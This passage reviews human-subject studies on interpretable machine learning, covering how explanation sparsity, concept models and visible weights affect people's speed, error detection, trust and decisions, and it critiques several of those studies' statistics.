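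The recognition task is also harder than reading an output layer, because the network normally supplies the concept values. It is closer to checking those values against the photograph to correct them. A list of 32 concepts is a drawback for someone doing that, since the participants overlooked more than 40% of the concepts present.

This experiment tested no list shorter than eight features, so it doesn't directly support the memory-span argument for five features per class. When participants could choose a list of four, only about 12% did.

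### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

One model can be much harder to read than another with the same number of terms. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity in decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. They had to work out the model's recommendation, check a recommendation, or judge whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

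The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take long breaks. The table gives the average extra time for a correct answer.

| Addition to the model | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
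| One more repetition of a relevant term | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Adding an intermediate concept, which is a combination of facts that the rules treat as a unit, had a clear effect in both the food and medicine settings. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant in either. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the model's length, which was significant only for foods according to the text but only for medicines according to the table of results.

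None of the additions significantly reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer on harder models. Someone with a fixed amount of time might make more mistakes instead. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, accuracy did fall as model size increased.

Lage and colleagues either named a combination of facts (a concept) and defined it separately, or wrote it out inside the rule. Surprisingly, participants took longer with the named version, by 13 seconds for medicines and 8 seconds for foods, even though it made the rules shorter. They may have lost time going back and forth between the rule and the definition.

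This result matters for concept models because they replace many pixels with a few names, but how much it matters depends on how familiar the names are. A reader without medical training knows what "red beak" means but would have to look up "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", so a sum of five such terms could take longer to read than a sum of ten familiar ones. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with more familiar concepts.

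### When a short explanation leaves something out

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested whether the best kind of explanation depends on the task. Each explanation was a list of weights that described how a model treated one input. They compared four kinds:

- Faithful explanations reproduce the model's output as closely as possible.
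- Sparse explanations have few non-zero weights.
- Robust explanations change little between similar inputs.
- The fourth kind is both sparse and robust.

The last three were as faithful as their restrictions allowed. Participants again dealt with aliens, this time as patients, and answered 30 questions after ten practice examples.

| Task | Result among all participants |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the model used a forbidden feature | Faithful explanations beat all the others |
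| Predict whether a change to one feature raises or lowers the output | Robust explanations beat sparse ones |
| Predict the output | Faithful explanations beat the sparse and robust kind |
| Predict the output under time pressure | No significant differences |

Sparse explanations did not perform best in any task. Of the 287 participants, 156 passed the comprehension checks, and they were split among 16 groups with a median of ten people each. Groups this small can reveal only large differences, so the study may have missed a moderate advantage for sparse explanations.

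Nofshin and colleagues expected sparse explanations to help people in a hurry, who have no time to multiply and add many numbers. According to the paper's text, sparse explanations did beat faithful ones under time pressure, but its table of results shows no significant difference when all participants are included. The researchers also analysed the better-performing half of each group separately. In that analysis, 13 of their 17 expected differences were significant, up from 7. However, it leaves only about five people per group and excludes those who struggled, who may most need a good explanation.

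The clearest result concerns the forbidden feature, a measurement called "glow", which the model often used slightly. Sparse explanations rounded this use down to zero. One participant stopped trusting the explanations after noticing that glow had zero weight even in practice examples where the model had used it.

A sparse output layer avoids this problem, unless someone shows only its largest terms. An auditor checking for forbidden features needs the complete list, even if other readers would prefer the top five.

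### Noticing the model's mistakes

In their first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model calculated its prediction were worse at noticing when the calculation went wrong. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, about as much as doubling the floor area would have. Participants who saw the model's weights, including the weight on bathrooms, stayed closer to this inflated prediction than those who did not.

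Whether the model had two or eight features did not strongly affect how well people corrected its mistakes, but whether they saw the weights did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. Participants could also see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who understood the model well had guessed a high number, which may have raised their price estimates. In the third experiment, participants estimated the price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared.

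The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but with the warning there was no significant difference. This fits the idea that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment. But all the models had only two features, and two weights are not much to take in. Seeing the formula may instead have made the prediction look well founded, which a warning would also counteract.

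If the effect carries over to image classifiers, using few features will not prevent it. Someone who reads that a bird has a high value for "red beak" and that this feature has a large weight may check the multiplication without looking at the beak. The third experiment suggests that a simple precaution is to have people judge the photograph before they see the model's explanation.

Visible weights helped the researchers design the unusual apartments. They noticed the model's large weight on bathrooms and worked out which homes it would overprice. Readable weights may therefore be more useful to a developer who searches for failures in advance than to a user who handles one case after another.

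### Trusting the model to the right degree

On ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates, so participants would have done better by following the model more closely. In the first three experiments, their estimates were about equally far from the model's prediction whether they saw the two-feature model with its weights or the eight-feature model without them. Experiment 1 was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a smaller effect remains possible.

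The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model after seeing its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is a participant's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure showed no significant difference between the two models either.

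In Experiment 1, participants were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the short visible model than in the long hidden one, but they didn't follow it more closely. In Experiment 2, even the difference in confidence was not significant. Asking people only how much they trust a model may therefore not show how they use it.

In the Clarity study by Panousis and Marcos, 50 participants judged from the active concepts whether a model was right, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The study used 100 bird photographs and eight models, and took each model's average rating as its trust score.

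| Property of the model | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision (share of active concepts that are present) | 0.94 |
| Sparsity (share of concepts that are off) | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

Only the first two correlations are statistically significant. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of Clarity, Panousis and Marcos used both to predict trust. The coefficient was 0.974 for Clarity and 0.001 for sparsity (p = 0.993). They concluded that the number of concepts on the screen did not affect trust.

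The regression can't support that conclusion. It used one average per model, which left only eight data points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.34 to 0.34 for the sparsity coefficient, so a one-standard-deviation increase in sparsity could raise or lower trust by about a third of a standard deviation.

The regression controlled for Clarity, which combines accuracy and precision with sparsity itself. If one of two models with the same Clarity is sparser, it must be less accurate or less precise. The regression therefore tests whether people prefer a shorter explanation that is worse in some other way. Controlling for precision instead would have been a better test of whether length matters.

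Still, precision probably mattered more to these participants than the length of the concept list. When Panousis and Marcos left sparsity out of the Clarity formula, its correlation with trust stayed the same. Models whose concept values came from human labels had an average trust score of 0.79, while those using CLIP's values averaged −0.03, which is close to "I can't tell". The participants were not bird experts, but many could presumably see when a listed concept was missing from the photograph.

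People in this study didn't have to predict the model's output or explain why it chose one species over another, so high trust doesn't mean that they understood the model. They also tended to trust the more accurate models less, so their trust was not clearly well placed.

Schrodi and colleagues also asked people whether explanations from their gated model or from the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues seemed more comprehensible. People strongly preferred the gated model, which keeps far fewer concepts active for each image.

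The two models also use different concepts, so the preference may have little to do with how many they use. The gated model's concepts come from inside the network, and in the paper's examples most of them are visible in the photograph. For one photograph of a car, the label-free explanation instead lists "chauffeur", "wealthy person" and "wedding". These examples show each model's five largest contributions and combine the rest into a single bar. If participants saw the same layout, both explanations looked equally short to them. Comparing the gated model with and without its gate would have isolated the effect of sparsity.

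### Making better decisions

Having a model clearly helped participants estimate the prices of ordinary apartments, but the number of features and whether participants could see the weights mattered much less. In Experiment 1, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found little difference between the four presentations, except that people who saw all eight weights did somewhat worse. That presentation also gave the worst results in Experiment 2. Showing the weights of a model with few features was thus better than showing all eight weights, but no better than showing the prediction alone.

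Participants without a model most accurately estimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Those who saw the model's weights did worse than those who saw only its prediction.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested how people make decisions with concept bottleneck models. In one study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten images of skin lesions using a model that was right on seven of them. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Depending on their group, players saw only the suggestion, saw it alongside the concepts behind it (such as the total value of their cards), or could also change the concept values and watch the suggestion update. Some players used an accurate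 model, and others used one that had been deliberately weakened.

Concept models brought people's decisions closer to the model's, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. This can happen with the skin model because it only classifies whether a lesion is malignant, so when its answer differs from a doctor's, exactly one of them is right. If the doctor switches to the model's answer in ten such cases and the model is right in five, agreement rises by ten cases but accuracy stays the same. Furby and colleagues found that changing concept values often increased people's trust in the model, but that this trust was sometimes misplaced.

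Of the 52 players who could change concept values, 29 never did, and neither did 5 of the 12 experts. According to Furby and colleagues, people had to interact with a model several times to understand how it decides, so those who never changed a value may have learned little from the list of concepts.

The studies included 12 experts and 104 players, with the players divided among eight groups, so they could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. They also provide no evidence about sparsity. The number of concepts was the same in every group, and the models used a small non-linear network to turn concepts into decisions, so participants had no weighted sum to read.

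### Lasso compared with group Lasso

None of these experiments compares how well people understand Lasso and group Lasso output layers. Vincent and Hansen compared the two penalties without involving human readers.

The Lasso favours a short list of features for each class, while the group Lasso favours a small shared set. Which layer is easier to use probably depends on how much of the model someone wants to read. In the experiments of Lage and colleagues, people took about six seconds longer for each new concept, but only a little longer when a familiar term was repeated. If this also holds for output layers, a person who checks one cardinal would find the Lasso easier, while a person who reviews all 200 species might save time with the group Lasso.

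Researchers could test this by fitting both layers to the same named concepts and matching them for accuracy. One group of participants would predict the scores of a single class, and another would work through many classes in a row. To show that either layer is more useful in practice, the experiment would also need cases where the model is wrong and a comparison group that sees only the model's predictions.
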